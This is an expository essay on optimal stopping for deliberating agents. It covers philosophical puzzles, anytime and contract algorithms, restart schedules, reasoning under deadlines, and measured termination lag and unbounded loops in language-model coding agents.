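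In the example where every success rate is possible, 100 successes and 100 failures show that the rate is close to 1/2, so the agent has little to gain from more simulations. If only 1/3 and 2/3 are possible, the agent knows no more after those results than it did at the start. But the chance of exactly 100 successes in 200 simulations would then be less than one in two million, and a sensible designer who saw that result would suspect that the agent's assumptions were wrong. This is a good reason for a hard cap even on an agent with an optimal stopping rule. A cap of 20 simulations would interfere with only one run in 3,300 if the assumptions were right, and would limit the loss if they were wrong.

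### Free or mispriced computation

The agent is guaranteed to stop only if c, the penalty for each simulation, is above zero. If c is zero, another simulation can't make the agent's decision worse on average, so the agent never has a positive reason to stop. A penalty that keeps shrinking can have nearly the same effect. If it is 0.001 for the first simulation and halves with each later one, the agent could simulate forever for a total penalty of 0.002.

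An agent that sets too low a penalty on computation deliberates for too long, but it still stops. If the true penalty per simulation is 0.001 but the agent uses 0.0001, the limit in the first example rises from 247 simulations to 2,497, and the agent may calculate that every one of them is worth running. An orchestrator would make this kind of mistake if it counted its own tokens but not those of its subagents.

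It can be hard to estimate how much an agent gives up by thinking longer, even when nothing is left out of the calculation. In Hay and colleagues' Go program, running a simulated game meant giving up whatever it would have been worth at a later move. They doubted that anyone could estimate this accurately, so they settled by trial on one millionth, on a scale where a win is worth 1.

### When there is no best option

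The guarantee also fails if the decision can keep getting better without limit, since the value of perfect information may then be infinite. The philosopher John Pollock gave an example in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. Unlike ordinary fine wine, which improves for a while and then goes bad, a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. On any given day, its owner would do better to wait until tomorrow, but an owner who always waits never drinks the wine.

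Subtracting a fixed penalty for each day of waiting solves the problem only if the improvement eventually slows enough. Suppose the wine's quality after n days is 1 − 1/(n + 1) and the penalty is 0.001 per day. The owner should drink it after 31 days, because the next day would add slightly less than 0.001. But if the quality rose by 0.002 every day forever, waiting another day would always be worthwhile, so there would still be no best day to stop.

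Philosophers disagree about what to do when every option has a better alternative. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, imagines a genie who will grant any level of well-being a person asks for. Sorensen holds that any choice is irrational because a better one was available. Pollock and several others think it is rational to pick some arbitrarily high level. Tucker distinguishes this from satisficing for its own sake, since someone who names a high level may still want as much as possible and settle for less only because no option is best.

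*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) makes the problem harder with a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. She wants most of all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she is better off taking the first piece, however many others she takes. If she takes finitely many others, she can add the first piece and still stay. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway, so she might as well have it. The same argument applies to every piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

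If Eve chooses all her pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues say, the mistake is to infer from the separate arguments for taking each piece that she should take them all. The inference would be sound with finitely many pieces, because some combination would be best and it would have to include every piece worth taking. But with infinitely many pieces, no combination is best, and Eve can only rank them, with a million pieces better than a thousand. If her enjoyment approaches some maximum, "take a very large number" is useful advice because it gets her close to that maximum. If her enjoyment grows in proportion to the number of pieces, even that advice has no clear meaning.

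If Eve decides about one piece at a time, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself. If she can commit irrevocably to stopping after a million pieces, she should do something like that, but if she only plans to stop there, she will have the same reason to take the next piece as she had before. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't bind herself, and is sure that her present choice won't influence later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. They think her reasoning is sound and her problem is that she can't bind herself.

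*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) rejects this defence, which depends on the principle that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham argues that the principle would have surprising consequences in other debates about decision theory and that philosophers should give it up. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls the underlying pattern "discontinuity at infinity". Each additional piece seems to be an improvement, but taking them all turns out far worse than the earlier outcomes would suggest. It also shows that someone could exploit such an agent for money even though the agent's preferences have no obvious defect.

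Binding also has to be very reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues note that if Eve had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each later piece, she would almost certainly slip infinitely often. For a software agent, an instruction to stop after 30 turns is roughly a plan, because the model can reconsider it at turn 31. A harness that ends the run at 30 is closer to a binding commitment, because the model can't change the cap unless the harness allows it.

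In another of their puzzles, which is closer to endless deliberation, a man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell in return for two days in Heaven. Each evening, before he has collected any of his reward, God makes the same offer again. He always accepts and spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues say he goes wrong by ignoring which later offers he will accept. An agent using the one-step rule ignores later computations in the same way. Ignoring later steps made the agent in the simulation example stop too soon, but it keeps this man from ever stopping, because his promised reward can grow without limit and he gets none of it until he stops. A coding agent that made one more real improvement before every planned delivery would likewise never deliver.

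### When deliberation changes the answer

In the cases so far, the agent used computation to learn facts that its thinking didn't affect. In a problem called Death in Damascus, deciding on one option is evidence that the other would have been better. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the problem in 1978, and *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) retells it. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death's appointment book, written weeks ago from very reliable predictions, names a city. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo, and he survives only if he isn't in the city named in the book.

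Causal decision theory tells him to judge each option by what it would cause, given his current beliefs about things he can't affect, such as what the book already says. If he thinks the book probably says Damascus, he should go to Aleppo. But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think the book says Aleppo, so Damascus looks better. If he then expects to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks better again. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* notes that this problem can send some decision theories into infinite loops.

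Whether the man's deliberation settles depends on how strongly he reacts to each reassessment. Let p be his probability that he will go to Aleppo, and suppose the book is always right and survival is worth 1. Then Aleppo appears to be worth 1 − p and Damascus p. Suppose that after each reassessment he raises p by k times Aleppo's apparent advantage, 1 − 2p, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. Starting from p = 0.9, this gives:

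| Strength of reaction (k) | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.525 |

With k = 1 he swings back and forth forever, but with either smaller value he approaches 1/2, where both cities look equally good and he has no reason to change his mind.

This is a simple case of the philosopher Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation, in which an agent becomes more confident that it will choose an option exactly when that option currently looks better than what the agent expects overall. Armendt reports that in Death in Damascus, this deliberation is guaranteed to settle if the agent's beliefs change continuously. If they change in separate steps, they may oscillate, but making the later steps smaller can ensure that they settle.

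At that point the man still has to go somewhere. He could toss a coin, though in one version of the story Death punishes people who do. Armendt treats the choice as an ordinary tie, so the man can pick either city. Frank Arntzenius, one of the three philosophers who devised Satan's Apple, proposes that deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many cases this proposal depends on miscalculating expected utilities, and tentatively favours a similar one by James Joyce. Schwarz points out that Skyrms sometimes describes the endpoint as merely having certain probabilities about what one will do. That description doesn't explain how the man gets from equal probabilities to an action.

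Stopping too early also matters, as an argument about a different case shows. The philosopher Andy Egan imagined Mary, who is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting would be worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot and doesn't expect to shoot, so she thinks she would hit. But most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Under causal decision theory, she should at first choose to shoot, which Egan considers a mistake. Armendt replies that this verdict is right only for her initial beliefs. As soon as she leans towards shooting, she has evidence that she would miss, and under the theory she should then refrain. Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, likewise says Egan's mistake is to make agents choose before they have processed all the available information about what their acts would cause.

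That advice ignores the time and effort that processing takes. If Death's appointment book is perfect, the man in Damascus dies wherever he goes, so reconsidering doesn't help him, even though each change of mind looks like an improvement at the time. He can also predict which way he will change his mind, which should warn him that something is wrong. A rational agent doing ordinary computations can't predict this, because its present estimate of an option should equal the average of the estimates it expects to have after another computation. When an agent can predict its own reversals, its estimates of what another round of thinking is worth are unreliable, and it may lose very little by limiting how many times it reverses.

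### The regress of deciding how to decide

Working out when to stop takes computation too. In the first example at c = 0.001, finding the optimal policy means working backwards through about 31,000 combinations of successes and failures. Suppose calculating 250 of these takes as much computation as one simulation. The whole calculation then takes as much as 124 simulations. At 0.001 per simulation, that is a loss of 0.124, nearly all of the 1/8 that perfect information could have been worth. Hay and colleagues show that the calculation grows with the square of 1/c, so dividing c by ten makes it a hundred times larger.

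The agent could first consider whether the calculation is worthwhile, but that also takes computation, and so does deciding how long to consider it. If every such decision requires an earlier one, the agent can never begin.

The statistician Leonard Savage raised a version of this problem in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). Under the standard theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it, even if that took more effort than the prize was worth. Savage wanted a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking, but he suspected, though he could not prove, that any such theory would lead to paradox. I. J. Good was less worried and accepted that accounting for this effort would often justify rough methods. Good also wrote about a similar hierarchy, in which people have probabilities about their probabilities. The higher levels are vaguer,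 but their vagueness usually matters less.

Holly Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, later asked whether someone who has to choose a method of deciding really faces this regress. John Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, wrote the regress as a sequence that starts with a problem P. F(P) is the problem of solving P while taking the cost of deliberation into account. F(P) is usually harder than P, and solving it leads to F(F(P)). Barton Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, built a mathematical model in which the whole sequence can be represented as a single problem, so that adding another level changes nothing. This suggests that the regress needn't involve the contradiction Savage feared, but it doesn't give an agent with limited time a way to reach the solution.

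One practical reply is to use a fixed rule that takes little computation, without deliberating about whether to use it. The agent then loses at most the difference between that rule and the best one. In the tests by Callaway and colleagues, replacing the blinkered rule with the optimal policy would have gained only 0.0037 per problem. An agent that used more than 0.0037 worth of computation to find a better rule for one such problem would be worse off. However, the agent needs some reason to think the difference is small. Callaway and colleagues could measure it because their problems were small enough to solve exactly.

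A designer can instead find the rule in advance and use it for many decisions. If finding a better rule uses up 37 units of value and the rule gains 0.0037 units per decision, the gains make up for the search after 10,000 decisions. Callaway and colleagues did something like this when they had a computer learn a rule from practice problems, as did Hay and colleagues when they tuned the stopping threshold for Go. The designer still has to decide how long to spend on the rule, but only once, before the agent has anything to do. If the agent's later tasks differ from the practice ones, the rule may be wrong for them, and the agent may not be able to tell.

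Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) defines a program as bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same kinds of situation. The program doesn't have to justify its stopping rule while it runs. Only its performance counts, and that already reflects all the time it uses, including any spent thinking about when to stop.

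By this standard, a crude rule can be better than a sophisticated one. In the first simulation example at c = 0.001, looking two steps ahead instead of one gains about 0.016 on average. If the extra calculation subtracts 0.02, the agent that looks two steps ahead ends up worse off. A designer should then pick the one-step rule, even though it sometimes stops when another simulation would have been worthwhile.

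The definition ends the regress for the agent, but the designer still has to find the best program, which can be extremely difficult. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine. That factor could be ten, which doesn't matter for a theorem but is expensive for someone paying by the token. Both standards also depend on which situations the designer has in mind, so a program that is bounded optimal for fixing small bugs may stop much too early on a large restructuring.

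### What the halting problem rules out

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, one could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will loop. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

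The *halting problem* means that no detector can catch every endless loop without false alarms, but a detector can still catch many. If a program has fixed memory, takes no outside input and makes no random choices, returning to exactly the same state proves that it will loop forever. With b bits of memory, it has at most 2ᵇ states, so it must eventually stop or repeat one. In principle, one could always find out which, but even 300 bits allow about 10⁹⁰ states.

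Such a proof is rarely possible for language-model agents. The model usually picks its tokens partly at random, and the files or websites it uses can change between turns. An agent that has made the same failed request four times may succeed on the fifth because a server has come back online. The OpenHands detector's rule of halting a run after repeated actions is therefore a reasonable heuristic, but it will sometimes stop a run that would have made progress.

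Turing's result doesn't prevent a harness from guaranteeing that a run ends. The harness can run an agent for up to 30 turns to see whether it finishes, and stop it if it hasn't. But the harness must also be able to interrupt a turn, because a turn limit won't stop a command that hangs during turn 12. An agent that runs commands therefore needs a time limit as well.

Knowing that a run would eventually stop wouldn't settle whether it should stop now. An agent could make 500 pointless edits and then finish, or be one turn away from a fix when someone cancels it. A proof that no later turn could improve the result would justify stopping, but such proofs are generally unavailable for the same reason that a perfect loop detector is. The value of computation requires only an estimate of how much the next turn is likely to help. A stopping rule based on such estimates can be useful even if it is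 wrong about some runs.

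## How do anytime algorithms decide when to hand over an answer?

A designer can estimate how much another minute of computation would help by running a program on many practice problems and recording how good its answer is after one minute, two minutes and so on. This works only if the program has an answer at each of those times, as an *anytime algorithm* does. A user can interrupt such an algorithm at any moment and get an answer, usually a better one the longer it has run.

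Dean and Boddy (1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. In their example, a robot must classify each object on a conveyor belt before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but the time it has depends on the belt's speed and how many other objects are waiting. A program that always needs five seconds is useless when the robot has four, so Dean and Boddy wanted programs that could pause and resume with almost no overhead, stop at any time with some answer, and improve that answer predictably. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, had already proposed weighing the benefit of more computation against the disadvantages of acting on a partial result, an approach later called *flexible computation*.

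### The performance profile

A *performance profile* gives the expected quality of an answer as a function of the computation spent on it. Suppose a program's average quality after t minutes is 1 − exp(−t/10), on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1, and each minute costs 0.02 on the same scale. The net value of stopping at time t is then

1 − exp(−t/10) − 0.02t

Quality rises at a rate of exp(−t/10)/10 per minute. This rate starts at 0.1 and falls steadily, so the program should run until the rate equals the time penalty of 0.02 per minute. That happens when exp(−t/10) = 0.2, or t = 10 ln 5, which is about 16 minutes. The answer is then worth 0.8 and the total time penalty is 0.32, leaving 0.48. Stopping after ten minutes would leave 0.43, and running for half an hour would leave 0.35. If the penalty were 0.04 per minute, the best stopping time would be about nine minutes, and at 0.1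 or more the program shouldn't start.

This calculation works because the returns diminish. Dean and Boddy also describe programs with "one-shot" profiles, which produce nothing until some fixed time and then a complete answer. These profiles have zero slope almost everywhere, so a rule based only on the next minute's improvement would stop the program immediately. The rule should instead compare the value of the complete answer with the value lost by waiting the full time it needs.

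### Programs that need to know their time limit

A *contract algorithm* must know its time limit before it starts, and may have no useful result if someone stops it early. For example, a route planner might use the limit to decide how finely to divide a map, and produce no route until it has processed every piece. A coding agent that hits a cap halfway through a restructuring may also have nothing usable. *Interruptible* algorithms are more flexible, but contract algorithms are typically much easier to design and maintain, according to *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018).

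*Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) shows how to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The agent runs the algorithm with a limit of one minute, then restarts it with two, then four, then eight, always keeping the answer from the longest finished run.

Doubling the time limit on each run loses less than a factor of four in time. The runs of 1, 2, 4, …, 2ᵏ minutes take 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 minutes altogether. Suppose an interruption comes at time T, after the run of 2ᵏ minutes has finished but before the next one has. The next run would have finished at 2ᵏ⁺² − 1 minutes, so T is less than 4 × 2ᵏ, and the longest finished run is longer than T/4. If a longer limit never produces a worse answer, the answer in hand is at least as good as one from a contract of T/4. A machine four times as fast would then fully make up for not knowing the deadline.

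The loss depends on when the interruption comes. Just before minute 15, the longest finished run is four minutes, so the ratio of elapsed time to that run's length is almost 3.75. At minute 15, the eight-minute run finishes and the ratio falls below two. If the interruption comes in the first minute, there is no answer to return, so the guarantee starts once the first run has finished.

Growth rates other than doubling give worse ratios. If each run is r times as long as the one before, the ratio can approach r²/(r − 1), which is 4 for doubling but 4.5 for either tripling or growing by half. Later researchers proved that no schedule on a single processor can guarantee a ratio below 4. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve a ratio of 4.

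### Watching the run

A profile is an average, and two different programs can have the same one. Suppose one program improves its answer smoothly, following the curve 1 − exp(−t/10) in every run. Another has a worthless answer until it finds the right one. It finds the right answer at a steady rate, after ten minutes on average, so the chance that it has done so by time t is also 1 − exp(−t/10). If nobody can see how the run is going, it is best to stop either program after 16 minutes.

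Watching the first program adds nothing, because its progress is already predictable. But if an agent can tell when the second program has the right answer, it should keep running it until then, because each extra minute has nearly a 10% chance of producing an answer worth 1 and lowers the net value by only 0.02. The average run takes ten minutes, a loss of 0.2, so the net value rises from 0.48 to 0.8.

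Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, give a general method for computing such plans. Instead of an average curve, they use a table of probabilities drawn from earlier runs, showing how likely each quality q′ is after another time step if the current answer has quality q. Let U(q, t) be the value of handing over an answer of quality q at time t, with the cost of time already subtracted. The most the agent can expect from that point is

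V(q, t) = the larger of U(q, t) and E[V(q′, t + Δt)]

This is the Bellman equation of the metalevel decision process, but one number, the quality of the current answer, replaces the whole list of results, which makes the equation small enough to solve. With ten levels of quality and 60 time steps, working backwards takes roughly 6,000 elementary calculations, all done before the run begins. During the run, the agent only looks up "stop" or "continue" in a table. The method is optimal if current quality is all the agent needs to predict further progress and monitoring the run takes no time or computation.

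Hansen and Zilberstein show that the one-step rule is optimal for anytime algorithms if applying it takes negligible time, the expected gain shrinks as the answer improves, and each minute of delay lowers the answer's value by at least as much as the minute before. One exception they mention is a method of probabilistic inference by Horvitz and John Breese, which is expected to improve the answer substantially only after several steps.

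Checking progress often has a cost. A coding agent may have to run a slow test suite or pay a second model to review the work. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore have the agent choose two things each time: how much longer to run, and whether to check at the end of that period or simply hand over the answer. For the second program above, the best plans are:

| Cost of one check | Best plan | Net value |
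|---|---|---|
| 0 | Check constantly and stop when the answer is right | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | Check every 3 minutes | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | Check about every 6 minutes | 0.62 |
| More than about 0.13 | Never check; hand over the answer after 16 minutes | 0.48 |

A check may also fail to show how good the answer is. Hansen and Zilberstein's example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. The program can measure its current tour, but the shortest possible tour might be 100 for one set of cities and 250 for another. A tour of 260 would be 2.6 times the shortest length for the first set but only 4% over it for the second. The agent can sometimes calculate a limit on how far its answer is from the best one, and otherwise has to estimate.

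### When to start over

An agent can also abandon a stalled run and start again. This can help a great deal when a program makes random choices and its running time varies widely on the same problem. Suppose one run in ten finishes in two minutes and the others take ten hours. Letting the first run finish takes nine hours on average. Restarting every two minutes takes ten attempts on average, or 20 minutes.

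The cutoff has to be right, though, because a program restarted every minute would never finish. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman solved this problem in 1993 for programs that always find a correct answer eventually. If the distribution of running times is known, a fixed cutoff is optimal. If it isn't, they recommend runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Every two runs of one length are followed by a run of twice that length, so the schedule spends about the same total time on each length. In the example, with lengths in minutes, it takes about 47 minutes on average. In general, its expected time is within a logarithmic factor of the best cutoff's. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) notes that solvers for logical satisfiability and constraint problems use these techniques.

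Restarting doesn't help when a run that has failed for an hour is as likely to succeed in the next minute as a new one. If a run has made real progress, restarting loses it. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) warns that Luby and colleagues' guarantee is about expected running time, and doesn't show that cutting off an AI agent's runs will solve more tasks within a fixed budget.

*Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested this on coding agents in four settings, with a total of 75,000 tokens per task. After 20,000 tokens, its policy restarted the runs that a failure predictor scored below the median. Compared with random restarts, this changed the share of tasks solved by −0.66 to +1.98 percentage points. Leaving every run alone did better than the predictor's restarts in all four settings. One likely reason is that a coding agent has already learned something about the code by then, and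 a restart discards that knowledge and leaves fewer tokens for the second attempt.

For mathematical reasoning, whether it is better to continue or restart depends on the model. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) compared the two choices for the next block of computation and measured how many fewer trials each solved than the better one. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, always continuing solved 9.74 fewer trials on average, and always restarting only 0.57 fewer. For Claude Opus 4.8, the averages were 2.24 fewer for always continuing and 3.14 fewer for always restarting.

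### Can a language model hand over an answer at any time?

A harness can cut off a model's reasoning after any token, but there may be no answer yet. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) distinguishes unfinished responses from correct and incorrect ones. To get an answer from unfinished reasoning, the harness has to prompt the model for one. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) does this in two ways for multiple-choice questions. The first method shows the model its unfinished reasoning in a new request, with further thinking switched off, and asks for its best answer. The second marks the reasoning as finished and begins the answer line, so that the next letter the model produces counts as its choice.

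Measuring answer quality at many stopping points gives a performance profile. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) samples several complete reasoning traces for each task, cuts them off at fixed token counts, has the model answer from each shortened trace, and averages the quality of the answers at each cutoff. The tasks include trip planning, competition mathematics and difficult science questions.

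The resulting curve need not rise from the start. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 53% of questions correctly without any written reasoning, but only 17% when its reasoning was cut short at half its token budget. At that point it behaved more like a contract algorithm than an anytime one. Even complete reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. With 30% of the budget, a Grok model still scored 80% to 90% in three formats of reasoning, while an OpenAI model scored 10% to 27%. Scores also depended on difficulty. Even with full budgets, they ranged from 79% to 100% on school mathematics and from 3% to 83% on competition problems. A profile measured on one model and one kind of task can therefore be badly wrong for another.

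Hansen and Zilberstein's method also requires information about the quality of the current answer. A harness can force a model to answer every 1,000 tokens, but each check takes extra compute and shows only what the model would answer, not whether it is right. Learned cut-offs for reasoning try to predict correctness from other signs. For a coding agent, a good test suite can supply much of the missing information, which makes monitoring more likely to be worthwhile.

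### What a deadline does to the value of reasoning

The calculations so far assume that an answer loses value steadily as time passes. With a hard deadline, an answer may keep its full value until the deadline and be worthless afterwards. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studies this case for language models that run automated laboratories. If the model's answer is late, the laboratory carries out a preset fallback action, such as rejecting the sample.

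A natural way to measure the value of extra reasoning here is to multiply the share of answers that arrive on time by the average gain of an answer over the fallback. Suppose the average gain is 0.2 and half the answers are on time. The product is 0.1. But the model may think longest about the cases where its answer helps most. If on-time answers gain 0.05 and late ones 0.35, the average is still 0.2, yet the laboratory gets only half of 0.05, or 0.025. When all answers are valid, the size of the error is

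(share on time) × (share late) × (average late gain − average on-time gain)

which here is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. It disappears if late and on-time answers are equally valuable, or if all the answers fall on the same side of the deadline.

To measure this, Barazandeh and colleagues simulated laboratory samples with known probabilities, so they could calculate the exact value of every decision. Accepting a good sample was worth 1, accepting a bad one −1 and rejecting one 0, minus a tiny penalty for removing it. They compared Claude Haiku 5.5's fast mode, which answers directly, with its thinking mode, which can reason first. Without deadlines, thinking cut the average loss from bad decisions from 0.268 to 0.057 over 1,200 cases. Much of that improvement came from the thinking mode not asking for further work when there was no time left to do it.

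In the deadline tests, the model could only accept or reject. With 60 seconds allowed, thinking was worth 0.123 more per decision than fast mode. With 2.1 seconds, the advantage fell to 0.005 because 54.5% of the thinking answers arrived in time. In another test, the clock started when the measurement became available, so the time spent preparing and spacing out requests also counted. That extra time alone made at least 96.5% of answers in both modes miss the 2.1-second deadline.

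The main experiment used recorded answers to 1,200 new cases. The prompts had allowed 60 seconds, and the researchers checked which answers would have met a 2.1-second deadline. About 45% of the thinking answers would have. Those gained an average of 0.0509 over rejecting the sample, while the late ones gained 0.2511. Multiplying the share of thinking answers that were on time by the average gain across all of them gives a predicted gain of 0.0726 per decision. Multiplying within groups of similar cases lowers the prediction to 0.0470, about the same as fast mode. The actual gain from thinking was 0.0230, less than half that of fast mode.

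In thinking mode, 96.1% of the on-time answers used no reasoning tokens. Answers with more than 400 reasoning tokens gained 0.526 on average, but none arrived within 2.1 seconds. The extra reasoning may not have caused the gain, since the model may have reasoned longer about cases where any good answer would have been valuable.

In a repeat with 300 new cases, separate averages again overstated thinking's advantage, although this time thinking delivered slightly more than fast mode, a difference too small to be conclusive. The direction of the error depends on the fallback. When the researchers rescored the same answers as if a late answer meant accepting the sample, separate averages understated thinking's advantage at four and six seconds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 already made good decisions in fast mode, and the researchers detected neither a benefit from thinking nor an effect of the deadline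 for that model. In a comparison of four models across 42 pairings of a deadline with a dollar value for a good sample, choosing a model by one kind of estimate instead of the other changed the net value in only four pairings. Separate averages can therefore misstate a mode's value without changing which one to pick.

Other users of the same computer can also make an answer late. On one graphics processor running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56 tripled the total output. But each thinking answer was generated at about half the speed, and the share that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. An orchestrator that starts many subagents on shared hardware could likewise produce more tokens but get fewer answers in time to use them.

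A laboratory can request both modes at once and use the fast answer unless the thinking one arrives in time. This works like a simple anytime algorithm. On recorded answers, averaged over five deadlines, it gained 0.0077 per decision over whichever single mode was better at each deadline, and cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live test at the two shortest deadlines was inconclusive. Each request cost only a few hundredths of a cent, so a gain of 0.0077 would cover the extra request if a good sample were worth more than about ten cents.

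## Do language-model agents run on too long, or stop too soon?

Language-model agents do both. Researchers can measure this better than the agent can, because they can save the work after every step and grade each version once the run is over. The grades show when the work was first good enough and how long the agent continued after that, or how much was still missing when it stopped.

### Continuing after the fix is correct

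Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, did this for coding agents on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks. The agent receives a code repository and a description of a problem, and has to produce a *patch*, a set of edits that solves the problem. Hidden tests determine whether the patch is correct. The researchers saved the patch after every step and later ran the hidden tests on each distinct version. The agent never saw the results, so they couldn't change its behaviour.

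If the patch first passes the tests at step F and the agent stops at step S, the *termination lag* is S − F. An agent that fixes the bug at step 10 and stops at step 50 has a lag of 40 steps, or 80% of the run. The benchmark gives it the same score as an agent that stopped at step 10.

The main experiments tested two open models, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, on 500 Python tasks and on 300 tasks in nine programming languages. These are the medians for the runs that ended with a correct patch:

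| Model and tasks | First correct patch | Agent stops | Termination lag | Lag as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Python | Step 30 | Step 48 | 16 steps | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, nine languages | Step 34 | Step 54 | 18 steps | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Python | Step 38 | Step 95 | 57 steps | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, nine languages | Step 50 | Step 108 | 56 steps | 54% |

Two commercial models showed the same pattern on the Python tasks. The median lag was 10 steps (54% of the run) for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 6 steps (36%) for GPT-6 Luna. When Qwen3-Coder worked in a different harness, its lag was 37% of the run, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on one harness. However, each agent attempted each task only once.

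Counting steps probably understates the extra computation, because the record the model rereads grows with each step. On the Python tasks, the text the model had to read grew by a median of 30% for Qwen3-Coder and 78% for Laguna between the first correct patch and the end of the run.

Most of the extra steps were checks. After the first correct patch, agents spent 48% to 63% of their steps running tests, writing new ones and building the project, and another 15% to 29% looking through files and past changes. Further edits to the code usually made up only 2% to 6% of the steps, but they reached 19% for an open model called Seed-OSS on a harder set of tasks.

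Those few edits can break a correct patch. In 1% to 8% of runs that reached one, the agent later broke it and ended with a wrong patch. On the tasks in nine languages, Laguna broke a correct patch in 39% of such runs. It repaired most of these patches before stopping, but 8% of the runs that had reached a correct patch ended unsolved.

### Why some of the extra checking is worthwhile

Not all of the lag should be counted as waste. Cim and colleagues know when the patch became correct because they ran the hidden tests. The agent couldn't run them, so it had to judge from its own tests and its reading of the code.

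One of their results makes the agents look more reliable than they were. Qwen3-Coder's first edit was already correct in 82% of the Python runs that reached a correct patch, which might suggest that it should have submitted that edit at once. But more than half of its runs never reached a correct patch. Across all the Python tasks, its first edit was correct only about 36% of the time. The same calculation for the other settings gives these approximate success rates:

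| Model and tasks | If it always stopped after its first edit | As it actually stopped | If it stopped at its first correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Python | 36% | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Coder, nine languages | 16% | 22% | 24% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Python | 41% | 56% | 59% |
| Laguna-XS.2, nine languages | 25% | 48% | 52% |

Stopping after the first edit would have cut Laguna's success rate on the tasks in nine languages almost in half. Stopping at the first correct patch would have been better than what the agents did, but it requires knowing the results of the hidden tests, so a real stopping rule can't achieve all the savings in the last column.

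A perfectly rational agent would also have some termination lag. Suppose a correct fix is worth $10 and an agent is 80% sure that its patch is correct. A check costs 10 cents, detects half of wrong patches and never rejects a correct one. The agent can repair half of the faults it detects. The first check is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $10, or 50 cents. If the patch passes, the agent becomes 89% sure, and a second, independent check is worth about 28 cents. After another pass, a third is worth about 15 cents. A fourth would be worth less than 8 cents, so the agent should stop after three. If the patch was correct all along, the researchers would record three checks as lag, although each was worth more than it cost when the agent chose it.

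An agent that began only 50% sure should run five checks. But the checks have to differ from one another, and the example doesn't justify a lag of 57 steps unless most of the steps are small parts of a larger check. Cim and colleagues sorted the steps by type but didn't measure how much each one could have revealed, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the lag was reasonable.

The benchmark also gives agents little reason to stop, because it limits the number of steps but gives no credit for using fewer. This makes it a fixed-budget problem. An agent that behaves the same way when a user pays for every step will run on too long.

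### Loops that have no limit

Every run in that experiment had a step limit, but some agent software has none. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for *infinite agentic loops*, which can keep calling a model, using tools or starting other agents with no effective limit.

One of their examples comes from an open-source project called Bisheng. Its code sends a conversation to a model. If the reply contains a web search request, the code adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and sends the longer version back. The loop ends only when a reply contains no tool requests, because the code sets no limit on passes or time. Any coding agent uses the same basic cycle, and it usually ends after a few passes. But if the replies keep containing search requests, the code will keep calling the model, with more text to process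 each time.

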